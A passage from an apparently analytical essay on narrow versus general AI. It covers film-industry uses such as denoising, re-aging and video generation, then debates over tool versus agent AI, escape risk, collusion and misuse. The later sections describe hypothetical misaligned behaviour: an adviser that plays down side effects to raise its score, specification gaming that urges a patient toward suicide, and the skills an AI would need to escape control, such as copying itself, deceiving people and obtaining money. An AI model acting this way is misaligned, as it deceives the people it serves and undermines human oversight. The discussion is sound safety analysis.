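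The network can distinguish a cup from a table because the renderer also supplies each surface's own colour, its distance from the camera and the direction it faces. Bako and colleagues found that a network given only the noisy picture blurred too much because it could not separate noise from detail. They also used separate networks for matt surfaces and glossy reflections, which have different kinds of noise.

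The networks trained for about two days on 600 frames from Pixar's *Finding Dory*, with noisy versions at 32 or 128 samples per pixel paired with cleaner ones at 1,024. On 25 test frames from *Cars 3* and *Coco*, which look very different from *Finding Dory*, the networks matched or beat the best existing methods. Denoising a high-definition frame took 12 seconds, while rendering it at 128 samples took about 100 hours of processor time.

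The weighted average also can't be brighter than the brightest pixel that goes into it or darker than the darkest, so the denoiser has very little scope to invent detail, though it may spoil some.

Disney Animation, Pixar and the effects studio Industrial Light & Magic (ILM), all owned by Disney, put a later learned denoiser into production. According to *Machine-learning Denoising in Feature Film Production* (Dahlberg, Adler and Newlin, 2019), it cut render times at Disney Animation and Pixar by a factor of two to four compared with their previous denoisers. ILM had not found any earlier denoiser good enough to use, and the new one cut its worst render times by a factor of two to three.

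Pixar's marketing manager, Dylan Sisson, reports a larger improvement in befores & afters' *The story behind RenderMan 25’s machine learning Denoiser* (2023). Without denoising, Pixar needed perhaps 2,000 to 4,000 samples per pixel. An older denoiser reduced that to about 512 on *Finding Dory*, and the learned one to around 64 on *Lightyear*. This last reduction is eightfold, well above the two- to fourfold saving in time. Some of the gap comes from comparing different films, but Dahlberg and colleagues also say that productions used part of the improvement to get better pictures instead of shorter renders. Render time is the more useful measure of what the studios saved.

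All these figures come from the companies that built the denoiser, but outsiders can test it themselves because it comes with RenderMan, Pixar's rendering software. An individual licence for the current version costs $595 (Pixar, 2025).

Disney adopted the denoiser midway through the production of *Ralph Breaks the Internet* and used it extensively without training it on any images from that film. But networks trained on colour made mistakes when the studios applied them to opacity, the record of how completely an object covers what lies behind it. A solid object might come out as 0.9999 instead of 1, which could leave bright pinholes when artists layered the pictures, so Pixar had to retrain the denoiser on opacity. The system is extremely narrow, since it needed retraining to handle another part of the same image file. It still over-smooths fine detail, so ILM's artists turn down its strength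 on close-ups of characters.

Studios have kept improving such tools without waiting for general-purpose models. RenderMan's 2025 release denoises the picture while an artist adjusts the lights. Path guiding learns where the light in a scene comes from and sends more paths that way. According to ASWF (2025), an industry foundation for open-source film software, Disney reported that OpenPGL, a path-guiding library, made scenes with complex lighting render 1.6 times faster on average. *Zootopia 2* was the first released film to use the library. These advances support the third premise, that engineers can keep improving narrow systems without general ones.

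### Digital crowds and younger faces

The battles in Peter Jackson's *The Lord of the Rings* needed far more fighters than anyone could animate by hand, so Stephen Regelous wrote a program called MASSIVE (Multiple Agent Simulation System in Virtual Environment). Each digital fighter perceives its surroundings through simulated sight and hearing, according to CGPress' *Massive Software announces crowd behavioral animation system* (2002). Intelligent Artifice's *Battle of Helm's Deep* (2002) reports that the program chooses each fighter's action, then selects and blends recordings of real people's movements to show it.

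MASSIVE used fuzzy logic to choose each character's actions, according to vfxblog's *Massive’s Stephen Regelous on future AI, competition and a Massive app?* (2016). In fuzzy logic, a condition can be partly true. Suppose a fighter's enemy is "close" to a degree of 0.8, and the fighter is "tired" to a degree of 0.3 and therefore "fresh" to a degree of 0.7. A rule to attack when the enemy is close and the fighter is fresh has a strength of 0.7, the lower of the two values. A rule to retreat when the enemy is close and the fighter is tired has a strength of 0.3, so the fighter attacks. When thousands of fighters in different positions follow such rules, the battle looks unchoreographed.

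MASSIVE can run up to half a million of these fighters, and more than 70 films have used it, according to NZ On Screen's *Stephen Regelous*. Regelous received an Academy Award for MASSIVE in 2004. The fighters choose actions in pursuit of a goal, which makes them agents of a sort, but they can act only inside a simulated battle. Calling them AI uses the term loosely, because their behaviour comes from hand-written rules rather than machine learning.

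Machine learning has made a clearer difference in changing an actor's apparent age. Studios can build a complete digital head, which is slow and expensive, or have artists paint over the face frame by frame, which can take several days for one shot. *Production-Ready Face Re-Aging for Visual Effects* (Zoss, Chandran and colleagues), which Disney's research arm published in 2022, presents an automatic alternative called the face re-aging network (FRAN). FRAN takes under five seconds a frame, so a four-second shot of 96 frames would need at most eight minutes of computation.

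The main obstacle was a lack of training data. A network could learn ageing from pairs of photographs of the same person at different ages, with the same expression and lighting, but nobody can collect such pairs for thousands of real people. The Disney team instead used models that generate imaginary faces. Existing methods for changing age in these models tended to alter a real person's identity, but they worked well on faces the models had generated. The team used these methods to produce many pairs of pictures, each showing one imaginary person at two known ages, and trained FRAN to turn one picture of each pair into the other.

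FRAN is a U-Net, a type of network that shrinks an image to capture its overall structure and then enlarges it again, with links that carry fine detail across. It works for ages 18 to 85 and changes only the skin of the face, so people on set still handle costume and hair. Artists can adjust the effect in particular areas. The comparison between days and seconds comes from FRAN's developers and leaves out the time artists would spend checking and correcting the result, but the saving would still be large after several hours of corrections.

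### How a video generator makes a shot

FRAN and the denoiser need a starting image, whereas a video generator can produce a shot from a written description. Most of today's generators use diffusion, which turns random noise into images in small steps.

Developers first collect a very large number of video clips with text descriptions. To save computation, an encoder network compresses each clip into a smaller block of numbers. If it shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and time by a factor of 4, five seconds of high-definition video (120 frames of 1920 by 1080 pixels) become 30 grids of 240 by 135, with a short list of numbers at each position.

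The developers then spoil the compressed clips with noise and train a second network to work out what they added. The mixture follows a simple formula:

noisy value = √*a* × original value + √(1 − *a*) × noise

The number *a* runs from 1, for a clean clip, down to 0, for pure noise. If an original value is 0.8, the noise value is −0.5 and *a* is 0.36, the noisy value is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.5), or 0.08. If the network estimates the noise correctly, a program can recover the original value: (0.08 + 0.4)/0.6 = 0.8. The network isn't given the answer, so it estimates the noise from the surrounding values, the description and what it has learned from other clips about how the world tends to look and move.

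To make a new shot, the generator goes through these steps:

1. A text network converts the prompt, such as "a tower block collapses in falling snow", into numbers.
2. The program fills a block of the right size with pure random noise.
3. The diffusion network guesses which part of the block is noise, taking the prompt into account. Many systems also make a guess without the prompt and exaggerate the difference between the two, so that the shot follows the prompt more closely.
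4. The program removes some of the guessed noise and returns to the third step, often several dozen times. Early rounds settle the layout and the main movements, and later ones fill in the detail.
5. A decoder network expands the finished block into ordinary video frames.

The network processes all the frames together, so each part of a frame can draw on information from elsewhere in that frame and from other frames. This keeps a coat the same colour while its wearer walks behind a pillar, although the method can fail, particularly in longer shots.

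Diffusion resembles the denoising of rendered frames, but a grainy render is a rough measurement of a scene that artists have built, while diffusion starts from random noise that holds no information about any scene. Everything in the generated shot therefore has to come from the prompt and the training data. If a director wants a lamp moved to the left, an artist can move it in a conventional scene and render the shot again. A generator has no such scene to edit, and revising the prompt may change the actor's face along with the lamp.

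Compression is another weakness for film work. *Denoising Monte Carlo Renders with Diffusion Models* (2024) applies diffusion to rendered frames but avoids compressed representations because decoding them causes significant problems.

Professional users get around some of these limits by giving the generator filmed material. One method adds only a moderate amount of noise to a real shot, which preserves its main shapes and movements. Artists at Eyeline, a Netflix-owned effects studio, use AI to change the location, crowd, lighting or even the camera position after an actor has performed the scene, rather than generating shots from text alone, according to Фильм Про's *«Не просто жмём кнопки»*, a Russian report on a talk by the Eyeline executive Mohsen Mousavi. Mousavi said that generative models can do 60–70% of the work, but that the last 30% is what counts in film.

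### What studios report saving

Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said in 2025 that *The Eternaut*, an Argentine science fiction series, contained the first finished generative AI footage in a Netflix original. Eyeline and the production team used generative AI to show a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. According to IBC, Sarandos said that they completed the sequence ten times faster than they could have with traditional tools, and that the show could not have afforded it otherwise. Film Stories reported that the show's budget was $15 million.

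The tenfold figure compares the finished sequence with an estimate, since nobody also made it in the traditional way. The Decoder's *Netflix used generative AI to create a VFX scene* points out that the scene also used virtual production tools, so AI may not account for the whole gain. If the show could not have afforded the scene by other means, the benefit was a better series rather than savings.

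Netflix's figures for 2026 are more modest and cover more footage. *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* (Gerut, 2026) reports that, according to Sarandos, the company made 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage for *The American Experiment* "twice as fast and at half the cost". Netflix also said that its partners had used generative AI on 300 titles so far that year, mostly after filming, for work such as crowds, opening views and historical battles. In March it bought the actor Ben Affleck's film technology company, InterPositive, reportedly for up to $600 million. The purchase suggests that Netflix believes in the technology, but Sarandos said in July that it was too early to judge the results.

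Sarandos made these statements to investors, who welcome lower costs. Netflix did not publish the budgets behind the comparison, and a company is likely to choose its most successful projects as examples. The number of titles is also hard to interpret, because a title counts whether AI altered one background or a whole episode.

Companies that sell the tools promise much more. In *This AI tech founder wants to kill the $200m Movie* (Dean, 2026), Flow Studio co-founder Nikola Todorovic says the technology can cut production costs by 95%. That is hard to believe for a whole film with a human cast. If effects take up $80 million of a $200 million budget, making them for nothing would cut the total by 40%. A 95% cut would leave $10 million for everything, including actors, sets and crew. The figure is more plausible for a single animated sequence.

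Studios are becoming more open about their interest in AI. Agence France-Presse's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026) describes a run of partnerships with AI start-ups. According to Cartoon Brew, Wētā and Amazon Web Services have agreed to develop AI tools for high-end visual effects rather than general use. These deals are evidence that studios expect savings, but film has nothing like Google's experiment with alternate days of traffic routing. A comparable test would give matched shots to teams with and without the generator, and have viewers judge the results without knowing which team made them.

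It is also unclear how much viewers gain. The $1,173 a year that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found for video services covers everything from home videos to football. Pixar's films, which consist entirely of computer-generated imagery, have grossed more than $15 billion at the box office. Nearly all of this value depends on conventional graphics, since Pixar had been making hit films for two decades before it adopted a learned denoiser. Film imagery supports the first premise less strongly than its fame suggests, because most of what audiences have loved in computer-generated films did not need AI. The learned components do save studios a good deal of time and money, and generators may eventually save more.

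### Jobs

A tool that does in minutes what took artists days reduces the need for that kind of work. FRAN automates painting that skilled people do by hand, and the learned denoiser spared ILM's artists some manual cleaning of noisy frames. Whether employment falls depends on what studios do with the savings. Sarandos expects Netflix to reinvest them in more programmes, and the company plans to spend about 10% more on content in 2026 than in 2025. More programmes would mean more work for effects artists, but each may need fewer of them. Netflix's figures cover speed and cost but not employment, so they can't show whether it will fall.

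Studios usually reply that AI gives artists better tools and leaves the creative decisions to them. Not everyone accepts this argument. Guillermo del Toro, who directed *Frankenstein* for Netflix, said in 2025 that he would "rather die" than use generative AI.

Actors have more bargaining power than effects artists, and AI was one of the issues in their 2023 strike. In June 2026 they approved a new four-year contract with studios and streaming services. Union leaders say it protects actors against synthetic performers (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*). The contract won 91.42% of the vote (SAG-AFTRA, 2026, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*), although only about 19% of eligible members took part. SAG-AFTRA represents performers, so the contract does little for the people who paint, light and assemble the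 shots.

### Copyright

The denoiser raised few copyright problems, because Disney's companies trained it on their own films. Developers usually train video and image generators on far larger collections, often without the owners' permission. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, whose models generate images and video, in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed a few months later. The studios complain that the models can produce characters such as Darth Vader and Bart Simpson.

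Midjourney replies that US copyright law allows it to train on protected images as fair use (Сизов, 2026, *Midjourney*). It also accuses the studios of hypocrisy, arguing that if they train their own models on unlicensed material, this would show that the practice is normal in the industry. A magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some information about their use of AI but rejected Midjourney's broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. The studios' lawyer, David Singer, called the requests a fishing expedition. He said his clients only want Midjourney to stop copying their films and programmes, and are not trying to stop AI technology or close the company.

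Midjourney has also tried to narrow the case by citing a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringements. The studios answer that the ruling still lets them sue a company that deliberately promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. On 29 September the court approved an arrangement for Midjourney to copy the training data for versions 4 to 8 of its models into storage that the studios' lawyers control, as PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports. The order concerns evidence and does not decide whether the training was lawful. A decision against fair use would make generators more expensive to build, since developers would have to license their data or, like Disney with its denoiser, use material they own.

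### Faked footage of real people

A studio that makes an actor look younger normally has the actor's consent. The same kind of technology can show people doing things they never did, and anyone with a generator can do this without a film crew or special skill. An actor may lose a fee or appear in an unwanted advertisement. A convincing fake can also damage the reputation of a politician or private person before anyone exposes it.

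Developers have responded with consent rules and filters. When OpenAI launched its Sora 2 video generator in 2025, some users made videos with the voice and likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. OpenAI expressed regret, strengthened its safeguards and issued a joint statement with Cranston and SAG-AFTRA. Such safeguards make casual misuse harder, but only in one company's product, and the actors' contract binds only the employers that signed it. Neither can stop someone from misusing an openly available generator on their own computer.

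## Which risks narrow systems avoid and which they keep

A route planner can plan a journey better than its owners can, but nobody worries that it will stop them from switching it off. The second premise of the separation argument, that narrow systems lack what makes AGI dangerous, depends on why the planner doesn't raise this worry. One explanation is that it is a tool, which displays an answer and leaves the driving to someone else. Another is that it is narrow, and could not plan an escape even if someone connected it to machinery. The explanations support different policies, because how general a system is doesn't determine whether it only gives answers or also acts on them.

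### Google Maps as a model for safe AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the institute, a research group trying to work out how to build a safe AGI. He complained that it took for granted that any AGI would be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post from the same year, reproduces this part of the essay.

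Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps was far more intelligent than he was at planning routes. As he understood it, the program scored possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displayed the best one. If he disliked the route, he could change the settings and get another, and nothing in this process would lead the program to trick him into accepting the first.

In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool presents it to a person, along with its likely consequences and other options that scored well. In the earlier example of a drive to the office after a crash, both would find the 17-minute route by the lane, but a tool would show it on a map and an agent would steer the car along it. Wherever programmers can separate the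 calculation from what follows, they can choose whether to build a tool or an agent. IBM's Watson answered aloud when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily list its candidate answers with their scores.

Karnofsky went further than the separation argument, because he thought that even an AGI could work as a tool. He argued that such a tool would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent. Earlier writers had discussed an "oracle", which they often pictured as a hostile agent that people lock in a box and question. Karnofsky's tool would have no aims of its own, so people would not need to confine it.

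Karnofsky had already heard several objections. Some people expected AGI to come from software that rewrites itself, and thought this process would produce an agent. He replied that developers could run a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and get a better tool. Others feared that a system might do something dangerous to collect data. His tool would treat its data as fixed and recommend that people collect more if that would help. A third group told him that competitors would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly. He thought that even if they did, the remedy was security against reckless developers, who would be unlikely to use anyone's theory of friendly AI.

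A Google Maps route search minimizes something, usually travel time, so Karnofsky was imprecise when he wrote that Google Maps has no single quantity to maximize. His definition of a tool still holds, because it allows a tool to begin by searching for the option with the best score. The route search is harmless because it compares only roads and sends the result to a screen.

### Yudkowsky's reply

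Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, answered later that year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (Yudkowsky, 2012). He accepted that a general planning tool might turn out to be the best design, but denied that it was an obvious solution or easy to make safe.

Part of his argument is that route-finding is unusually tractable, because standard methods find either the best route or one within a known margin of it. He contrasted this with the Rubik's Cube. A program can calculate exactly what any sequence of moves will do, but nobody has a perfect measure of how far a scrambled cube is from being solved. It took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. People did this by studying the puzzle's structure and inventing new algorithms. A planner that could outdo people at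 such problems would have to do original research and write its own code, which route-finding doesn't require.

Karnofsky described his general tool as a few lines of code that predict the outcome of every possible action, score each outcome and report the best. Yudkowsky pointed out that this sketch leaves out how the program would work out what the user wants, predict how actions will affect the world, find good plans without checking every possibility, and explain the result. Google Maps needs only a simple version of each ability. The user types in a destination, and the map shows all the consequences of a wrong turn.

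The explanation is a less obvious source of danger than the plan. A route planner's score for a road does not depend on how the driver will react to the screen, but an adviser that predicts the consequences of its own advice selects its words for their effects. Suppose an AI medical adviser is scored by how many patients recover, and a treatment works for half of those who take it. If the adviser describes the side effects honestly, 60% of patients take the treatment and 30% recover. If it plays them down, 90% take it and 45% recover. A search for the highest score selects the misleading description, even though no programmer told the adviser to deceive and it only displays text.

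Developers could change the measure, but this may cause a different failure. Yudkowsky repeats a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is near and unavoidable because it predicts that the patient will respond by suicide. The plan succeeds by the measure the program was given, since it gets rid of the disease at no cost. The later essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists related hazards. For example, a question-answering system might steer its users towards easy questions, or favour changes that make the world simpler and therefore easier to predict.

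Karnofsky's safeguard is that a person reads the plan before anyone acts on it. A driver can look at a map and see where a route goes. But in Yudkowsky's example, a program recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer, and a doctor can't tell by reading the sequence whether the protein will fold into the predicted shape. AlphaFold has since weakened this example, because a laboratory could now use one narrow system to check the shape another program predicted, though it would still have to find out whether the protein cures cancer.

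Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that nearly all software works as a tool. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs place orders without human input, usually because getting it wouldn't be worth the trouble. He did not say that any particular failure was certain. He admitted that he had made little progress in stating precisely what people gain by approving a machine's suggestions.

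### Why the route planner is safe

Karnofsky was right about route planners, and Yudkowsky's reply does not suggest otherwise. The hazards Yudkowsky described arise in programs that model their users or invent new kinds of plan. Yudkowsky had the better argument about general tools, because a plan can be unsafe to follow even if the program that produced it cannot carry it out. His argument also applies to a few narrow systems. A video recommender that selects whatever keeps people watching does only one job, but it can exploit people's weaknesses because it chooses its output for its effect on them.

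Karnofsky had conceded part of this before he wrote his essay. In a phone and email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who took the risk of an AGI disaster very seriously, he agreed that a general prediction tool would be "enormously dangerous" because it would help its users get whatever they wanted (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*). He worried more that a person would use the tool to gain control of the world than that another program with a strange goal would take control of the tool.

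Tallinn thought such a tool would be inherently unstable, because anyone could write a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried the tool for what to do next and then did it. In his example, the master program queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless somebody connects the two, and that doing so is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

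Engineers have since combined route planning with self-driving cars that carry paying passengers. This was difficult, but many reasonable people wanted to do it. The combined system is an agent and can injure people on the road, but it does not acquire money or hide from its owners, because its software plans only journeys and manoeuvres. This is good evidence that a route planner is safe mainly because it is narrow. Being a tool gives less protection, since people can give a tool the means to act whenever they find it worthwhile.

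The history of language models supports the same conclusion. The early ones were general and mostly answered questions, much as Karnofsky had imagined. One view in *can we evaluate the tool versus agent agi prediction*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, is that both sides were "fairly wrong" because AI had become more general than supporters of tools predicted but had stayed "extremely non-agentic". The claim about agency is now out of date. GPT-6 Astra operates software directly, and a standard way to build an agent is to use a program much like Tallinn's master, which feeds a model its goal and latest results and then carries out its replies.

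Karnofsky had assumed that experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned about AI risk, and he thought the difference between tools and agents might be one of them. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016), he explains that he gave up that assumption after getting to know researchers in the field.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

A more recent account treats the danger as a combination of properties, so a system can have one or two of them without being an AGI. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, reads the letters A, G and I as autonomy, generality and intelligence. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He proposes the following tests:

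- Autonomy is strong if a system can carry out many-step tasks or complex actions in the real world without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so.
- Generality is strong if a system has a wide range of uses, performs tasks that its developers did not specifically train it for, and can learn new ones.
- Intelligence is strong if a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system has to do this across a broad range of tasks.

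Autonomy, generality and intelligence would be worse in combination than separately. If a system lacks autonomy, a person decides whether to take each step. If it lacks generality and goes wrong, it cannot get around an unfamiliar kind of obstacle, such as a locked account or a suspicious engineer. If it lacks intelligence, it will probably fail at whatever it attempts. A system with all three could act unsupervised, adapt when people tried to stop it, and often succeed.

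Aguirre rates AlphaFold as intelligent but not general, and driverless cars as autonomous but not general. The other ratings below apply his tests.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Render denoiser | Weak | Weak | Unclear |
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Driverless car | Strong | Weak | Strong if it drives as well as an expert |
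| GPT-6 Astra | Strong | Strong | Strong in several fields, disputed overall |

The denoiser is hard to rate because there is no obvious human expert to compare it with. An artist can clean up a noisy frame by hand, but wouldn't do it by calculating weighted averages of 441 pixels, as the denoiser does. The denoiser's safety does not depend on how it is rated.

A driverless car's rating would affect how strictly it is regulated under Aguirre's proposed rules. Morris and colleagues put a fully self-driving car at the exceptional or superhuman level, which would make it strong in two properties. Its developer would then have to register it before training and pass independent safety audits before selling it. A clumsier car would be strong only in autonomy and face lighter requirements. This makes sense if the purpose is to catch systems on their way to AGI, but it seems backwards for road safety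 because the clumsier car is more dangerous.

People can also disagree about whether a system is general. Aguirre counts MuZero as general. This DeepMind program learned chess, Go and dozens of video games without being told the rules, but its developers trained it separately for each game. If a system is narrow whenever it needs retraining for a new task, each trained version of MuZero is narrow and only the training method is general.

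Astra is the only system in the table that could have all three properties. It still fails more than a quarter of the tasks on the OSWorld 2.0 test of computer use, so someone who requires expert performance in every area could deny that its intelligence is strong. Nobody could reasonably deny its autonomy or generality, so the disagreement is about how close it is to having all three properties, and with each new model there is less reason to doubt that a system has them.

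Aguirre warns that pushing one of these properties very hard tends to raise the others, and that an extremely capable general system may be difficult to keep passive. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to build the kind of superintelligent tool Karnofsky describes. It matters less for a denoiser, which could improve for decades without becoming any better at unrelated tasks or at acting on its own.

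### Whether a specialist could escape

To escape from human control, a system would probably have to find weaknesses in computers, copy itself to other machines, obtain money, deceive or persuade people, and keep a plan going for a long time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that narrow systems are unlikely to have the general knowledge this requires. Its examples are programs that predict protein structures, play chess and detect cancer in medical images. Such programs can be far better than people in their own fields without having any ability that would help them escape.

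Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, is a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. He and his colleagues divide agency into three components: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others), and intelligence (which includes knowledge and the ability to reason with it). They claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers of losing control, and that removing any one would prevent most of those dangers.

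This is more precise than Karnofsky's statement that Google Maps has no aims. A chess program does have a goal in this sense, because it favours winning over losing. It remains harmless because it can only make chess moves and has knowledge only of chess. Google's travel-time model has no goal, because the company trained it only to predict accurately. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories. If its training rewards only accurate probabilities, it prefers no outcome, but if its developers double the weight of one category, it acquires a preference.

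They also suggest making specialists safer by using a general AI without goals of its own to generate training data for a single field. Developers could choose a field that gives the specialist no expertise in hacking or persuasion. They would then have strong grounds for believing that it could not escape by itself, even if it were superhuman at its job. The method requires a general system first, so it supports the second premise but somewhat weakens the third.

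The qualification "by itself" matters because a group of specialists may have skills that none of them has alone. One agent might find flaws in software, another write persuasive messages and a third move money. Together they would have much of what an escape requires. Bengio and colleagues point out that the agents could collude without being programmed to, as long as cooperating at people's expense brought each one closer to its own goal.

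Economists have observed a very simple version of this. In simulations published by Emilio Calvano and colleagues in 2020, pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or being instructed to collude. When one cut its price, the other retaliated, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Choosing a price is much simpler than planning a joint escape, but the simulations show that narrow programs can come to cooperate against customers while each pursues its own profit.

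Another exception is a narrow agent that finds a way to build a more capable version of itself. This is hard to imagine for a route planner but easy to imagine for a system that specializes in AI research, which could produce an AGI by doing its one job well. A system that specializes in hacking poses a similar problem, since breaking into computers and copying files is most of what a program needs to do to spread. Limiting a system to a few tasks therefore doesn't guarantee protection from these risks, because they depend on which tasks it specializes in.

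The claim about missing knowledge rests on argument rather than experiment, though it is consistent with experience so far. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 were made from general-purpose models, and there is no comparable case involving a chess program or a medical scanner. Even so, Bengio and colleagues say only that narrow agents might operate safely if developers also restrict their actions, for example to driving a car or running a drug-discovery robot. They regard AI with no agency as the safest kind, but acknowledge that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and carrying out the answers. To guard against this, they propose that a second AI estimate the probability that an answer will lead to harm, and withhold the answer if the estimate is too high.

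### Chemical and biological design

A narrow system that never acts can still help someone commit mass murder. Aguirre compares tools to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger. Both can kill, but people know how to manage the dangers of a chainsaw. His three properties are designed to identify AGI. An expert virology model that only answers questions would be strong in just one of them, intelligence, which puts it in the same category as a chess program. Aguirre suggests in a note that such a model should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive.

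The best-known demonstration is an exercise that Fabio Urbina, of the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, and three co-authors described in 2022. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, the company redirected its drug-discovery software towards toxic molecules. In less than six hours the software proposed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons.

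The software only produced a list of compounds, and the team did not make any of them. Some of the predictions were probably wrong, and producing a nerve agent takes skill, equipment and ingredients that governments control. But the software did in an afternoon what would have taken chemists a long time, and it did so without autonomy or a wide range of abilities.

Biological design could have worse consequences, because some pathogens spread from person to person. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a US National Academies review of the available tools, found that AI could help design relatively simple things such as toxins, but that no existing tool could design a new virus. It also stressed that someone would still have to make a design work in a laboratory.

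The conclusion about viruses soon needed qualifying. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI models trained on genomes had designed working viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses are harmless to people, may help treat infections, and are much simpler than the viruses that cause human epidemics. Still, the result came only six months after the National Academies' report, so any assessment of what these tools cannot do should include its date.

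General-purpose models create a somewhat different danger. A specialized design tool is mainly useful to someone who already knows a lot of biology, whereas a chatbot can explain the basics to a beginner and help when something goes wrong. A society with only narrow AI would be safer because beginners wouldn't have that help, but a trained biologist with bad intentions could still misuse a specialized tool.

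### Autonomous weapons

A weapon that finds and attacks targets without a human operator is an agent, and it may be an extremely narrow one. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had deployed weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone, that were programmed to attack without a data connection to their operators. The panel did not say whether the drone had killed anyone in that mode.

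Making an autonomous weapon narrow limits what it can plan but not how many people it can kill. A small group could launch thousands of drones that need no pilots, whereas the size of an attack with piloted drones depends on how many pilots are willing to take part. Some pilots might also refuse to fire on civilians, and software has no such check unless its developers build one in.

Armed forces often reply that a person will approve each attack, which makes the weapon more like Karnofsky's tool. But human approval may not prevent mistakes. In March 2003, the computer of an American Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. Yudkowsky worried that people would be unable to check a superhuman planner's advice, but the Patriot crew had the same difficulty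 with a much simpler machine because they had so little time.

### Automated trading

Aguirre lists trading bots as examples of strong autonomy, and they have caused serious accidents despite having very little intelligence. On 6 May 2010, US shares lost roughly a trillion dollars and regained most of it in just over half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the crash to an already volatile market and one large automated sale.

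An investment company had set a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program was to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, presumably to keep the sale small relative to the market. This rule fails when high-speed trading raises the volume without bringing in new investors to buy. Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 900. High-speed trading programs buy some of these and pass them back and forth, which raises the volume to 40,000, so the program sells 3,600 in the following minute. On the day of the sale, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

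Bengio and colleagues use the term "goal misspecification" for an objective that fails to capture what its developers intend. They are writing about advanced AI, but the selling rule has the same flaw, even though it is simple enough to describe in a sentence. The crash also resembles the congestion that navigation apps can cause, because each program did roughly what its owner had asked and the harm came from the way the programs interacted.

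The episode ended when an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds and prices began to recover. None of the programs could get around the pause. An agent with the same badly written goal and broad skills might have moved its sales to another market or disabled the safeguard in advance.

People cannot always stop a faulty narrow system quickly. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital flooded the market with unintended orders. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and one of their attempted repairs made the problem worse. The firm lost more than $460 million and had to be rescued by investors. The software did not resist shutdown, but a fast system can do enormous damage before people understand what is happening.

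### The version of the premise that survives

A defensible premise is that a narrow system cannot escape human control by itself, as long as its field does not supply the skills for an escape and its actions stay within that field. The stronger claim, that narrow systems lack everything that makes AGI dangerous, goes too far. Route planners, denoisers and AlphaFold easily meet the two conditions. So does a driverless car, although it may still hit someone. A system that specializes in hacking, persuasion or AI research does not meet them.

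The modest conclusion requires only this weaker premise, because enjoying accurate arrival times and well-rendered films does not involve accepting any risk of losing control to a machine.

The strong conclusion needs more support, because a rule that banned AGI and permitted everything narrow would not address the risks from nerve agents, autonomous weapons and runaway trading programs. These risks require controls on particular uses, such as checks on who can order dangerous materials or automatic halts in markets. Not building AGI would make some of these controls easier to maintain, because a general agent with a harmful goal could operate a narrow design tool as readily as a human expert and could run many copies of itself.

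## Whether specialised systems perform as well as general ones

The third premise of the separation argument is that engineers can build and keep improving narrow systems without general ones. Google's travel-time model and Disney's denoiser support this premise, but both predate capable general-purpose models. Whether specialised systems can still perform as well as general ones depends heavily on the task.

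### The bitter lesson

Much of the worry about narrow systems goes back to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computing power beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Building researchers' knowledge into a program helps at first, but progress then levels off, and eventually a rival approach overtakes it by using far more computation for search or learning. Sutton argues that this happens because computing keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, a researcher who spends ten years refining a program by hand will finish when the same money buys 32 times as much computation.

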